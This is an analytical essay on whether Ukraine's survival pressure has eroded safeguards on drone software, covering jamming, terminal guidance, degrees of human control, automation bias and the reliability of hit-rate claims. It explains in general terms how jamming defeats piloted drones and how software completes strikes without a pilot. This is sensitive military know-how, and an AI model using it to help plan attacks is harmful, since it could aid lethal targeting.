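# AI safeguards in Ukraine's drone war, and what they show about caution under threat

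## The drone war and the pressure to automate

Russia's war against Ukraine is the first in which armies have used drones, or uncrewed aircraft, on an industrial scale. Most of these drones are small and cheap. A human pilot usually flies them by radio, but software does a growing share of the work between take-off and impact. Ukraine is the smaller side and is fighting to remain a state. A common claim is that a threat to survival erodes caution, and people who study competition between AI developers say something similar about companies and governments that fear losing a race. Ukraine's drones offer a way to test this idea by looking at what happened to their safeguards, meaning the rules, checks and design features intended to prevent a weapon from doing unintended or unlawful harm.

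The war began in 2014, when Russia seized Crimea and backed an armed revolt in the Donbas, Ukraine's industrial east. In 2021 President Vladimir Putin wrote that Russians and Ukrainians were one people. On 24 February 2022 Russia invaded on a far larger scale, from the north, east and south, and sent troops towards Kyiv to bring down the government. Ukrainian forces held the capital, and the Russian army left the north within about six weeks, but in September Russia declared four more Ukrainian regions part of its territory. Ukrainians therefore had good reason to think that defeat could end their state.

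### From a few thousand drones to millions

Both sides had flown drones since 2014, mostly to look for targets. After 2022 drones became the main weapon, partly because Ukraine at times ran short of artillery shells. Molloy interviewed 38 people for *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army's research centre. He attributes 60 to 70 per cent of Russia's damaged and destroyed equipment, and about 80 per cent of battlefield casualties, to small drones. Nobody outside the two armies can check these percentages. The finding that drones inflict more casualties than any other weapon is better supported, because it also appears in New York Times reporting from late 2025 and early 2026, cited in Dasdan's *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2026).

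Ukraine's drone production grew rapidly. In 2022, according to Molloy, seven Ukrainian companies were making about 5,000 drones a year. Dasdan, citing the Polish research institute OSW, puts output at about 2.2 million in 2024, with more than 4.5 million forecast for 2025. Molloy reports that Ukraine's forces used more than 200,000 a month on average in 2025.

The figures for 2026 conflict. In July, President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine was producing 10 million drones a year and aimed to reach 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). A month earlier, a senior defence ministry official had put output at four million a year (Korshak, 2026, *Ukrainian Military Calls on NATO Allies to Help*). The two men may have been counting different things, and both speak for a government that wants its allies to pay for more drones. In October,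 the ministry said its procurement agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and received almost 3.7 times as many. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reported those numbers, but its headline presents the rise in deliveries as a rise in production. Deliveries on that scale are hard to reconcile with output still near four million, but they do not confirm 10 million.

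Most of these aircraft are short-range, but Ukraine also builds drones that fly hundreds of kilometres into Russia. It launched an average of 300 of them a day in August 2026 and plans to reach 1,000 a day, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026).

### How an FPV strike works, and how jamming breaks it

The typical weapon is the FPV ("first-person view") drone, a small, cheap attack drone whose pilot wears goggles that show the view from its camera. A reconnaissance drone usually finds the target first. A crew hidden some kilometres behind the front then launches an FPV carrying an explosive charge. The pilot flies it to the area, looks for the vehicle or soldier, and steers the drone into the target. Pilots are accurate enough to aim for the open hatch of an armoured vehicle. The cheapest FPVs cost about $400, according to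 *Human vs. Machine*, an undated opinion essay in The Cipher Brief on autonomy at the Ukrainian front.

A piloted drone depends on two radio links, one carrying the pilot's commands to the drone and one carrying video back. A jammer broadcasts noise on the frequencies these links use, and if the noise is strong enough, the receiver can't pick out the real signal. In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, which favours a defender whose jammer is near the target. If a drone is 10 kilometres from its pilot and 100 metres from a jammer of equal power, the noise reaches it 10,000 times stronger than the pilot's commands. The pilot therefore tends to lose control in the last seconds, when control matters most. Hills and trees make this worse, since a drone that dives towards the ground may drop out of the pilot's line of sight.

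Crews respond by changing frequencies. In 2023 most FPVs used two bands, around 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025, Molloy found, they were spread from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, so each side needed many more jammers and still had gaps in its coverage. Newer digital links also switch frequencies many times during a flight. Jamming remains a threat despite these changes. A Ukrainian soldier told Molloy that modified antennas let a shop-bought drone fly 15 kilometres out and back instead of three, but only with luck and without interference.

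The best-known estimate is that only about one exploding drone in ten hits its target, and that the rest fail because of jamming or because the target is too far away for the pilot's radio. Dasdan takes this figure from a March 2026 New York Times report by Andrew Kramer and treats it as one account, not as a measurement. The true rate must vary with the sector, the drone and the crew, but even a rough figure helps explain the pressure to automate. If one $400 drone in ten gets through, each hit takes $4,000 in drones and ten flights by a pilot whom the enemy is trying to find. If one in two gets through, each hit takes $800 in drones and two flights.

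Two remedies for jamming have spread. The first is a fibre-optic cable, about as thick as a human hair, which unspools behind the drone and carries commands and video as light, so there is no radio link to jam. But the spool adds weight, the cable's length limits the drone's range, and the cable can snag or break. The second is onboard software, above all terminal guidance, which steers the drone over the last stretch to a target that a human has already chosen. By late 2025, according to reporting that Dasdan cites, some Ukrainian drones could lock on to a target, then pursue and strike it with no further human involvement.

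Software defeats jamming by letting the drone finish its attack without the pilot, but a cable defeats it while leaving the pilot in control until impact. So jamming alone does not force an army to take decisions away from people. However, each cable-guided drone in the air still needs its own trained pilot, and Ukraine is short of people.

### Too few soldiers, and pilots as targets

In January 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, the new defence minister, disclosed that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and that around two million men were evading mobilisation. These figures were embarrassing for a minister to publish, which makes them more credible, although he had just taken office and could leave the blame with his predecessors. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, cites them alongside estimates from Western and Ukrainian analysts of an overall shortfall of 300,000 personnel.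 Front-line units often had 50 to 60 per cent of the soldiers they should have had, and some had 30 per cent. In some sectors no more than 12 soldiers held five to ten kilometres of front.

Drones fill part of that gap, which makes their crews valuable targets. Since 2024 a Russian drone unit called Rubicon has hunted Ukrainian operators, their vehicles and their antennas well behind the front. An unnamed brigade reported losing up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a single week, according to The Cipher Brief. That is surely an extreme case, but a force that takes months to train its pilots could not sustain such losses for long. Wounded soldiers, meanwhile, now wait 24 to 72 hours for evacuation.

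Fedorov concluded that Ukraine "needs to remove UAV [drone] operators from the battlefield". In the near term he wanted operators to control drones from anywhere in the country, and The Cipher Brief describes full drone autonomy as the final aim. Remote piloting would protect the crews and keep a human in charge, but it needs a connection that survives enemy jamming at the drone's end. The pressures from jamming and pilot losses therefore reinforce each other. A cable can get around jamming and remote control can protect pilots, but software that finishes a strike on its own could do both, and might one day let a single operator handle several drones.

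### Who runs the drone war

Authority over the drones and their software is spread across the state and a crowded private industry:

- The defence ministry sets policy and buys most of the equipment. Zelensky dismissed Fedorov in July 2026 after six months in the post, as Livingstone (2026), in *Fedorov out as Ukraine’s defense minister in major government shake-up*, reported; by October the minister was Yevhen Khmara.
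- Brave1, which the government founded in 2023, funds defence technology and speeds its path from inventors to the army.
- The Unmanned Systems Forces are a separate branch of the armed forces devoted to drones and other uncrewed vehicles, the first of its kind in the world. Ordinary brigades also have drone companies of their own.
- The Defence AI Center A1 is the ministry's artificial-intelligence centre, with the declared purpose of speeding up and improving decisions on the battlefield.
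- Private makers design and build the drones. There were more than 500 of them by 2025. The Fourth Law, for instance, makes AI-equipped FPVs, and Fire Point makes long-range attack drones.

Delta, Ukraine's digital command system, connects the units by combining drone video, sensor data and reports on one map that soldiers can open through the web. A reconnaissance crew that spots a gun under a tree line can mark it on the map, and a commander or strike crew elsewhere can see the mark and act on it. Drones supply 86 per cent of the targeting data available to Ukrainian commanders, by Molloy's figure, so much of what Delta shows comes from their cameras. Ukraine has added software that searches this video for enemy equipment and proposes possible targets. Delta matters for safeguards because, although it doesn't fire weapons itself, a human decision to strike often starts from what appears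 on its map.

### Three degrees of human control

Arguments about such weapons mainly concern how much control a human has over the "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking.

A system with a *human in the loop* uses force only after a human authorises it. A clear example is an FPV pilot who recognises a truck and flies the drone into it. A drone with terminal guidance also counts if the pilot picked the truck before the software took over, although the pilot may be unable to call off the attack once the link is gone.

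With a *human on the loop*, the system can use force by itself while a human watches and can stop it. The Cipher Brief's example is Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor designed to detect and destroy incoming Russian drones without a human approving each interception.

Under *full autonomy*, the system selects and strikes targets with no human authorisation or supervision. An example would be a drone sent over a stretch of enemy road with its radio off and instructions to attack the first armoured vehicle its software recognises. Ukraine's stated policy keeps the final decision with a human. The Cipher Brief reports that full autonomy is rare and that most software is limited to terminal guidance, navigation through jamming and collision avoidance. The press reports behind Dasdan's account likewise indicate that weapons able to identify, rank and pursue several kinds of target without human action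 had not appeared by the end of 2025, though makers on both sides were experimenting with automatic recognition. Armies have reason to keep their newest weapons secret, so these reports are better evidence that such weapons were uncommon than that none existed.

The categories also describe how a drone is used more than the drone itself. The same drone can move from the first category to the third if someone changes its settings or a pilot launches it without picking a target.

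### The war in December 2026

The ground war has almost stopped moving. In early December, CIA director John Ratcliffe described "virtually a strategic stalemate" (Culverwell, 2026, *Putin could turn to diplomacy if Russia's winter offensive fails*). Ivan Torres's weekly analysis, *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn* (Jomini of the West, 2026), counted a sixth straight week of net territorial loss for Russia at the end of November, though the smallest of the six. Torres judged it very likely that Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas had run out of force. That is one analyst's assessment, and Russian troops still took some ground north of Kharkiv that week.

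Ukraine's existence as a state is still in danger, even though the front has slowed. Russia is bombing power plants, substations and bridges to try to break the country over the winter, and in the first days of December it struck Kyiv daily. Ukraine has stepped up long-range attacks, including on Moscow and St Petersburg. Both sides also use software in the fighting, and Zelensky has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027, according to Kakissis (2026) in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*.

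Zelensky has offered a ceasefire along the present front line. Moscow demands the parts of the Donetsk and Luhansk regions that its army has failed to capture. Zelensky puts the land Russia still wants at 6,000 square kilometres, and *Ukraine's president is ready to freeze the war where it stands* (Zoria, 2026) reports his forecast that Russia would lose a million troops taking it. Talks in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November ended without a breakthrough. As of 4 December, the parties had set no date for the next round, according to *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* (Fenbert, 2026).

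## What counts as a safeguard and as its erosion

A country that could lose its existence has reason to want any military advantage it can get now, even at some later cost. People who say that a threat to survival erodes caution often stop there, but the claim needs more support. Written out as an argument, it has three premises:

1. A threat to survival raises the value of immediate military advantage.
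2. Safeguards cost speed or effectiveness.
3. Nothing else holds the safeguards in place.

The conclusion is that a threatened state will drop its safeguards.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, make a similar argument about future AI systems that people might fail to control. They use the term "deployment pressure" for the way wartime shortages of time and resources favour hasty deployment over safety. They judge this mechanism plausible but highly dependent on how much the safety measures reduce performance, and on whether that loss outweighs armed forces' preference for reliable, predictable weapons. Both conditions put the second premise in doubt. Some safeguards help a military more than they hinder it, because they stop drones from being wasted on wrecked trucks or, worse, attacking their own side.

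The third premise is doubtful too. Law, military training, soldiers' own sense of right and wrong, and pressure from allies can all keep a safeguard in place after it has become a burden. Ukraine relies on foreign weapons and money, and the worse its position becomes, the more it needs to avoid alarming the governments that send them.

### Predictions that could fail

The argument is easier to test as a simple comparison. Let *c* be the military advantage a state gives up by keeping a safeguard, *w* the weight it places on that advantage, and *h* the combined strength of what holds the safeguard in place, such as law, allies and concern for civilians. The state keeps the safeguard as long as *h* is greater than *w* × *c*. A threat to the state's survival raises *w*. If *h* is 10 and *c* is 4, the state keeps the safeguard when *w* is 1 or 2 and drops it when *w* reaches 3.

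If *h* were zero, the state would drop every burdensome safeguard even in peacetime, so the threat would not explain why it drops them. The third premise therefore makes more sense as a claim that *h* is too small to withstand a large rise in *w*. Read that way, the argument yields three predictions.

If the pressures to keep each safeguard are about equally strong, the most burdensome safeguards are likely to go first. Ukraine would contradict this prediction if it kept a more burdensome safeguard and dropped a less burdensome one.

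Safeguards that also improve performance should survive, because for them *c* is negative and a higher *w* strengthens the case for keeping them. A likely example is the separate set of test images kept by the Avengers team, which develops Delta's target-spotting software. The set includes tanks under camouflage, in bushes and behind anti-drone nets, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from CSIS, a Washington research institute. Testing on these images shows how often the software raises a false alarm. Fewer false alarms mean fewer mistaken strikes and fewer wasted ones.

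Safeguards that are easy to keep on paper will probably remain there after people stop applying them. Leaving a rule in place takes almost no effort, and repealing it may offend allies, but applying it takes time and people.

Survival pressure is a poor explanation for a safeguard's weakening if it began before the danger rose, or if the safeguard weakened just as much in countries that face no invasion.

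### How threat affects risk-taking

The first premise sounds like common sense, but two well-known theories disagree about how people and organisations behave under threat.

According to prospect theory, people take more risks when they are facing a loss. In their 1979 study, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between a certain loss of 3,000 Israeli pounds and an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000. The gamble loses more on average (3,200), yet 92 per cent chose it. When the same sums were gains, 80 per cent took the certain 3,000. By analogy, a government that expects to lose ground steadily might gamble on a weapon that could go badly wrong. But the choices in the study were hypothetical and involved money, so they are weak evidence of how a government at war would decide.

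Threat-rigidity theory suggests the opposite. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, argued that a threatened organisation takes in less information, concentrates control at the top and falls back on what it already knows how to do. They based the theory on a review of earlier research and collected no new data. They expected dissent and looser control instead in groups that blame the threat on their own failings or do not expect to win. Rigidity also differs from caution, because an army that clings to its habits will keep testing weapons carefully only if it did so before.

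*Cognitive Underpinnings of Institutional Persistence and Change* (George, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2006) tries to reconcile the theories by proposing that organisations try something new when they stand to lose resources, as a university might when its funding is at risk, and conform when they stand to lose control. An invasion threatens both. When decision-makers cannot tell which kind of threat they face, George and colleagues expect them to combine symbolic and practical responses that do not match. An army might then affirm a rule in public while its units work around it. The paper's propositions are theoretical and concern organisations seeking legitimacy. George and colleagues also concede that under extreme uncertainty and loss, prospect theory's predictions come to resemble those of threat-rigidity, which is a problem for anyone applying prospect theory to national survival.

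In *Old Habits Die Hard*, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed four decades of writing on threat-rigidity and concluded that researchers still need to clarify which threats produce it and under what conditions.

Ukraine's record fits prospect theory better, at least for new technology. Bondar (2024), in *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*, another CSIS study, found that an "existential need" after the 2022 invasion made both government and companies more willing to experiment with AI. Much of the work came from volunteers and small firms whose engineers dealt directly with front-line units, not from a tightening hierarchy. But Bondar set out to explain rapid innovation, so the study may pay less attention to offices that froze. Willingness to try a new weapon also doesn't imply willingness to give up protection against its mistakes.

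### Five safeguards and five fates

The argument applies to any safeguard, but five matter most for drone software:

- Human authorisation of strikes means that a person decides which particular object or person to attack.
- Testing before use shows whether a drone and its software do what the maker promises, including in bad weather and against decoys.
- Legal review establishes whether a new weapon, or a new way of using one, would break the law of war. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires such a review, and Ukraine is a party to the protocol.
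- Records that allow later inquiry include video, software logs and the names of those who approved a strike. Without them, investigators can't tell a software error from a human one.
- Control over data and technology keeps footage and software away from the enemy and from people who might misuse them. Ukrainian makers encrypt the software on their drones, for instance, which also slows Russian attempts to copy it.

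These safeguards partly compensate for one another. A pilot who looks at each target may catch an error that testing missed, so weak testing matters more once the pilot stops looking.

Five things can happen to a safeguard in wartime. Suppose an army requires a pilot to confirm each target before terminal guidance takes over.

The rule is *kept* if, two years into the war, pilots still have time to recognise the target and sometimes refuse it.

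It is *repealed* if the ministry issues a new order that lets the software attack any tank it recognises inside a marked zone.

A safeguard is *kept in name only* if the order still stands but the software sends one pilot 600 proposed targets an hour, and the pilot, with six seconds for each, approves them all. The Cipher Brief treats this as the harder problem in Ukraine. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP, 2024) called it "nominal human control" in a statement to UN talks on autonomous weapons, and pointed to research on automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a machine's suggestions.

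A safeguard is *moved to an earlier stage* if nobody confirms individual targets any more, but before launch a commander checks for civilians and then approves the area, the time and the type of vehicle. The commander may have more time to think than a pilot in the last seconds of an attack. But the earlier check does not protect a bus that drives into the area after launch.

The rule was *never present* if the army had not ordered pilots to confirm targets and they did so only because the drone could not attack without them. Once software lets the drone attack without a pilot, civilians may be less safe than before, although nobody has relaxed a rule.

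Repealing a rule counts as erosion if the rule gave real protection, and so does keeping a rule in name only. Moving a check to an earlier stage counts only if it then protects people less well. Having no safeguard in the first place is not erosion, but it may be just as dangerous.

### How the evidence can mislead

A missing capability can look like restraint. CSIS found no full autonomy on the Ukrainian battlefield and reported that decisions to attack remained "squarely in the human domain". The same study gives immature technology, above all AI, as the main reason. An army doesn't show restraint by forgoing a weapon it can't build. Better evidence of restraint would be commanders still requiring a human decision when they had a system that worked well enough to strike without confirmation and stood to gain from using it that way.

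Ukraine has no legal or policy definition of an autonomous weapon, and Ukrainian sources often use "autonomous" for anything unmanned. A report that a brigade has fielded "autonomous drones" may therefore describe aircraft that only hold their course when jammed.

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. The study draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, many of whom gain if people believe that figure. It also notes that Ukrainian forces expect these drones to strike within a "reasonable radius", not at a specific point on the target, so some of the successful strikes may be less precise than readers would assume. Commercial interest can also lead a company to stress caution. Quantum Systems, a German-based company that supplies reconnaissance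 drones, told CSIS that final decisions should stay with human operators, which may well be true but is also what many of its customers want to hear.

Officials have allies to reassure. In 2024 Deputy Defence Minister Kateryna Chernohorenko addressed the first meeting on carrying out the American-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy. According to Ukrinform's *Ukraine among world leaders in battlefield tech development, testing*, she said that Ukraine used AI to save lives while Russia used it to destroy hospitals, and that some Ukrainian AI systems were already in use at the front. In a later submission to the United Nations, Ukraine warned that "hasty integration" of underdeveloped AI into weapons could increase civilian casualties. The submission listed only international commitments from 2023 or later and cited no domestic rule. Such statements give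 allies a standard to hold Ukraine to, but they are weak evidence of what drone crews do.

Statements against the speaker's own interest deserve more weight, such as a maker's admission that its software confuses tractors with armoured vehicles. Contracts and written orders show what officials paid for or required, but not what pilots did. The best sources on what pilots did are wreckage examined by independent engineers and matching accounts from soldiers in different units.

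### What rules Ukraine had before 2022

Showing that the war weakened a safeguard requires knowing how strong the safeguard was beforehand. Ukraine was already fighting in the Donbas before 2022, but the full-scale invasion that year sharply increased the danger to the state as a whole.

Ukraine had almost no safeguards on AI in weapons that the war could weaken. Bondar describes regulation of military AI as "absent before the invasion" and finds that Kyiv had not made AI a defence priority. Drones in the Donbas at the time carried no AI, so humans had to choose the targets.

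The civilian record is also thin. On 2 December 2020 the cabinet approved a Concept for the Development of Artificial Intelligence, a general policy document, and gave the digital ministry three months to plan how to carry it out, Ukrinform's *Ukraine approves artificial intelligence development plan until 2030* reported. The measures for 2021 to 2023 needed 14.39 million hryvnias from the state budget, then about $500,000, according to Rubryka's *Government approves Concept for Development of Artificial Intelligence by 2030* (2020). An entry in the OECD's policy database, *Concept for the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), submitted by Ukraine's contact point, lists "the absence of a legal and ethical framework" among the problems the Concept addressed.

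The Ministry of Education and Science of Ukraine then drafted a fuller national strategy, *Національна стратегія розвитку штучного інтелекту в Україні 2021-2030* (2021). Its title page has blanks for the date and number of the presidential decree that was to approve it. The OECD entry still listed a national AI strategy as "forthcoming" in 2025, which suggests that the decree was never issued.

International commitments went a little further. In 2019 the countries in the UN convention on certain conventional weapons, including Ukraine, endorsed 11 non-binding guiding principles on autonomous weapons. One is that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. The *Joint Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) reaffirmed the principles. The duty of legal review under Article 36 is binding and covers AI weapons like any others, but the existence of that duty does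 not show that anyone carried out the reviews.

Testing had a clearer baseline, because Ukraine already had a formal process for approving new weapons before the invasion. Bondar reports that this process took more than two years and that a defence ministry programme launched in 2023 aimed to cut it to about 45 days. It is harder to measure how much protection was lost, since some of those two years surely went to paperwork.

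Besides survival pressure, the digital ministry's approach to regulation helps explain the lack of AI rules. The ministry preferred voluntary guidelines to strict rules for business in general, and extended that approach to defence. Ukraine might have left military AI unregulated even without an invasion, though perhaps for less time.

Since 2022, documents about military AI have multiplied. Ukraine endorsed the Political Declaration, and its Unmanned Systems Forces wrote a doctrine covering units from squad to battalion. In March 2026 the armed forces approved a concept for using AI and formed units to test it in combat, according to dev.ua's *The Armed Forces of Ukraine approved the concept of using AI*. Many of these documents exist to speed AI up, so their number is weak evidence that the war has made Ukraine more cautious. For example, the defence tasks in the Ministry of Digital Transformation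 of Ukraine's operational plan for a new AI strategy begin with a funding programme and a "Defence AI Factory".

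## Which steps of a drone strike software now performs

The second premise of the argument, that safeguards reduce speed or effectiveness, may be true of only some of a pilot's tasks. A strike has seven steps: navigation, detection, classification, target selection, tracking, terminal guidance and damage assessment. Ukrainian software now helps with each, though rarely with all seven on the same drone. In late 2024 a Reuters report in The Christian Science Monitor, *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, described dozens of AI systems in use on a small share of the fleet. In August 2026 the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, in *Smart weapons*, put the number at more than 70. The ministry wants every front-line drone to have computer vision, so many evidently still lack it.

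### What the software and the human each do

Jamming cuts off satellite positioning as well as the pilot's commands. To navigate without satellites, a drone compares its camera's view of the ground with maps stored on board. Long-range drones depend on this because they must cross a 60-kilometre-wide belt of jammers along the border. People plan their routes in advance to avoid air defences, and a route can have more than 1,000 waypoints, according to CSIS. FPV pilots fly most of the way themselves, although one common module, the VGI-9, can hold height, speed and direction while the drone crosses a jammed area. Weather can make the cameras unreliable. In a test described in the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, light rain sent an AI-guided attack drone off course for about 20 minutes before it recovered.

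Detection means noticing that something in the picture may be a target. A neural network trained on labelled images searches the video and draws a box round anything that resembles a vehicle or a person. Ukraine does this routinely with reconnaissance footage. In the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, a deputy defence minister put the volume at more than 50,000 video streams a month. According to the ministry, Delta's Avengers software finds 70 per cent of the enemy equipment in such video and takes 2.2 seconds for each item. Those figures don't include the rate of false alarms. RBC-Ukraine's *Штучний інтелект шукає цілі для ударів по ворогу* reported the ministry's claim that AI saves analysts up to 90 per cent of their time at this stage.

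Soldiers disagree about how well detection works on the attack drone itself. In *«Знайшов – уразив»*, Мартищенко quotes one who told Radio Svoboda that AI draws a box around a target from a kilometre away, when the pilot may not see it at all. But an anonymous officer of the Unmanned Systems Forces said in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that in battlefield tests the software regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots spotted, even after training on footage of Russian tanks. Cameras may explain part of the difference. A National Guard programmer told Euromaidan Press that detection becomes unreliable when a target is only a few pixels across, and good cameras are expensive.

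Classification assigns a type to whatever the software has detected. ZIR, a Ukrainian kit that fits most strike drones, distinguishes infantry, tanks, trucks, minivans and civilian cars, among others. But CSIS researcher Kate Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that nobody had solved how to tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. The founder of the German firm Lancelot Systems says its model identifies Russian targets with over 80 per cent certainty. That figure is the model's confidence score, which may differ considerably from the share of its answers that are right. So a person still has to judge who or what the software has detected.

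Official policy leaves target selection to the operator, and most accounts from soldiers and makers fit that policy, but some cases are borderline. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) reported that X-Drone, a Ukrainian company, has trained software to hunt for a fixed object such as an oil tank and hit it without a pilot. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект змінює сучасну війну та прискорює роботу дронів* (2026), which summarised a Financial Times account, describes drones that recognise dozens of categories of military object, with the operator setting the parameters before launch. If the operator sets only an area and a type of vehicle, the software chooses the specific vehicle.

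Tracking software follows the chosen object from one video frame to the next. Terminal guidance then steers the drone by the object's position in the picture. If a truck drifts left, the drone turns left until the truck is back in the centre. Simple trackers follow a patch of pixels and can lose it when the truck drives into shadow, while newer ones recognise the truck itself.

Sources disagree on how common terminal guidance is. The Kyiv Independent calls it fairly standard on FPVs, but The New York Times found in December 2025 that drones under full human control were still far more abundant. NORDA Dynamics, one of the makers, had supplied more than 50,000 modules by then, enough for about a week if Ukraine uses 200,000 drones a month. According to InternetUA's summary, Ukraine now says that AI-assisted strikes rose tenfold in 2026, but without a starting figure the claim doesn't show what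 share of strikes they make up.

People still do most damage assessment. A second drone films the result, and people watching the video log what the strike destroyed. The ministry lists assessment among the tasks that involve AI but does not say how large AI's role is.

### The Fourth Law's guidance module

The Fourth Law sells a small camera and computer board for about $70 that fits the usual FPV frames. In a demonstration CSIS watched, the pilot flew the drone using its ordinary video link until a truck appeared in a magnified part of the picture, then flipped one switch. A red square closed around the truck. From then on, one algorithm followed the truck, another flew the drone, and a neural network kept correcting the truck's outline. The attack continues even if the video link fails.

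Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the company's founder, wants to reduce the pilot's role much further. His five-stage plan ends with drones that take off, find a target, bomb it and land by themselves. He told the BBC in 2025 that thousands of such systems could be in place by the end of 2026. Reporting from 2026 doesn't support that prediction. Euromaidan Press interviewed more than a dozen developers, military insiders and analysts and found each function in use separately, but no drone that combined them all. In September, UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* reported that AI still could not fully replace the operator.

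### Bumblebee

The Bumblebee, a quadcopter from a venture led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, also uses software earlier in the strike. According to the maker's sales pamphlet, summarised by the drone news site DroneXL (2026), it highlights soldiers, bunkers and vehicles before the pilot notices them and navigates through jamming. Pilots can fly it from anywhere with an internet connection. By spring 2025 Bumblebees had made more than 1,000 combat flights, according to the pamphlet. Pilots told The New York Times that they had flown thousands more since.

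The newspaper described one of these strikes, at the village of Borysivka near the Russian border. Ukrainian soldiers believed a Russian drone team had moved into some warehouses there, and Russian jammers had stopped two ordinary drones from hitting them. A pilot known as Lipa brought in a Bumblebee. His navigator checked the video against a digital map and agreed that they had the right building, and Lipa flipped the switch. The drone lost its link on the way down but still hit an outer wall. It was unclear whether the strike hurt anyone. Two people had confirmed the target, but they were relying on signs another drone had spotted earlier, and neither could have stopped the attack after the link failed.

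In a 2025 agreement, Schmidt's company promised Ukraine "hundreds of thousands" of drones that year and more in 2026, according to Trimble's *Ukraine Partners With Eric Schmidt To Mass-Produce Drones*. That figure was a plan for all the company's drones, so it doesn't show how many Bumblebees reached the front. UNITED24 Media reported that Ukrainian forces have also used a later model, the Hornet, against Russian supply lines.

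### Coordinated drone groups

With The Fourth Law's module and the Bumblebee, a pilot still decides when to attack. Software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer makes that decision instead. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Uses Autonomous Drone Swarm Against Russian Forces* describes a standard mission in which one reconnaissance drone and two drones with small bombs attack a Russian trench. The bombers coordinate which goes first, and the group adjusts if a battery runs low. An unnamed officer said his unit had used the system more than a hundred times, usually with three drones. Other units had flown eight together, and Swarmer had tested 25.

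According to Mezha, three people can run a mission that would otherwise need nine. A three-drone mission still takes one person per drone, so the software would do little to ease Ukraine's shortage of soldiers unless the groups of drones were larger.

The headline of Cherevko (2025), *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets*, suggests that the drones find their own targets. In The Decoder's narrower description, a human marks the area to be attacked, and the drones then work out the timing and method without further intervention. A human therefore chooses the target, such as a trench, but perhaps not when the bombs fall or which part of it they hit. The human check comes earlier, and how much protection it gives depends on how tightly the operator draws the area and how soon the attack follows, since soldiers there may try to surrender in between. All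 these accounts go back to one Wall Street Journal report from September 2025, which quoted the company and a Ukrainian officer who used its product. According to Firstpost, Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, thought the operations fell short of a full swarm.

### How often the drones hit

Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, states that AI raised the accuracy of FPV strikes from 30–50 per cent to around 80 per cent, but names no origin for the figures. The lower range matches what operators told CSIS about highly skilled pilots. Most small FPV missions, they said, succeeded only 10 to 15 per cent of the time. Other claims start from different baselines and arrive at much the same result:

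| Without the software | With it | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 10–20% | 70–80% | CSIS, from interviews with officials, soldiers and makers |
| 30–50% | About 80% | Kirichenko, origin not named |
| 20% | 80% | Azhnyuk, on preliminary results from one brigade, in the Kyiv Independent |
| Not given | Over 70% | Bumblebee's sales pamphlet, in DroneXL |

The figures in the second column agree, but they may not be reliable or independent. Two come from sellers, a third comes partly from sellers, and Kirichenko's may repeat one of the others. It is also unclear which flights they include. A pilot can switch on terminal guidance only after the drone reaches the target. Suppose 100 drones take off, jamming and bad weather bring down 40 on the way, and 48 of the remaining 60 hit. The software then succeeds in 80 per cent of attacks but only 48 per cent of flights. Comparing that 80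 per cent with a piloted hit rate counted from take-off would exaggerate what the software adds.

Pilots' accounts are much less favourable, especially for moving targets. Bohdan, a pilot in the 110th Mechanized Brigade, called AI targeting "raw, unfinished tech" in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*, and said it performed poorly against vehicles on uneven ground. Heorhii Volkov commands a drone unit in the 13th Khartiia Brigade, the brigade that flew the Bumblebee at Borysivka. He said trees interfered with the software and it could mistake shiny puddles for vehicles. In one operation, his team turned it on only after a first drone had hit the target. He found the software most useful when a target was already burning and easy to see.

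*The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, 2025) cites a similar account that a Ukrainian manufacturer gave in May 2025. The manufacturer, which had little reason to invent faults, said terminal guidance normally worked on fixed-wing drones that fly longer distances, but quadcopters had trouble following moving targets, and FPV cameras could not recognise objects 500 metres away.

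Makers advertise hits on vehicles moving at 64 kilometres an hour (ZIR) or 80 (VGI-9). The makers and the pilots may both be right about the conditions they know. New York Times journalists watched a NORDA drone chase a car for half an hour and close in on it every time, but that was in daylight over open fields, with a clear view and no other traffic. The pilots' complaints are also from 2025, when software was changing fast, so they may be out of date.

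The figures that Ukraine released in 2026 don't show whether software raises the hit rate. The ministry's 70 per cent figure is for detection in video, and the tenfold increase is in strikes, not hits. An independent test would record every launch, including those that never reached a target, and compare software-guided drones with those controlled by cable or ordinary radio in the same sector.

### Twenty seconds without a pilot

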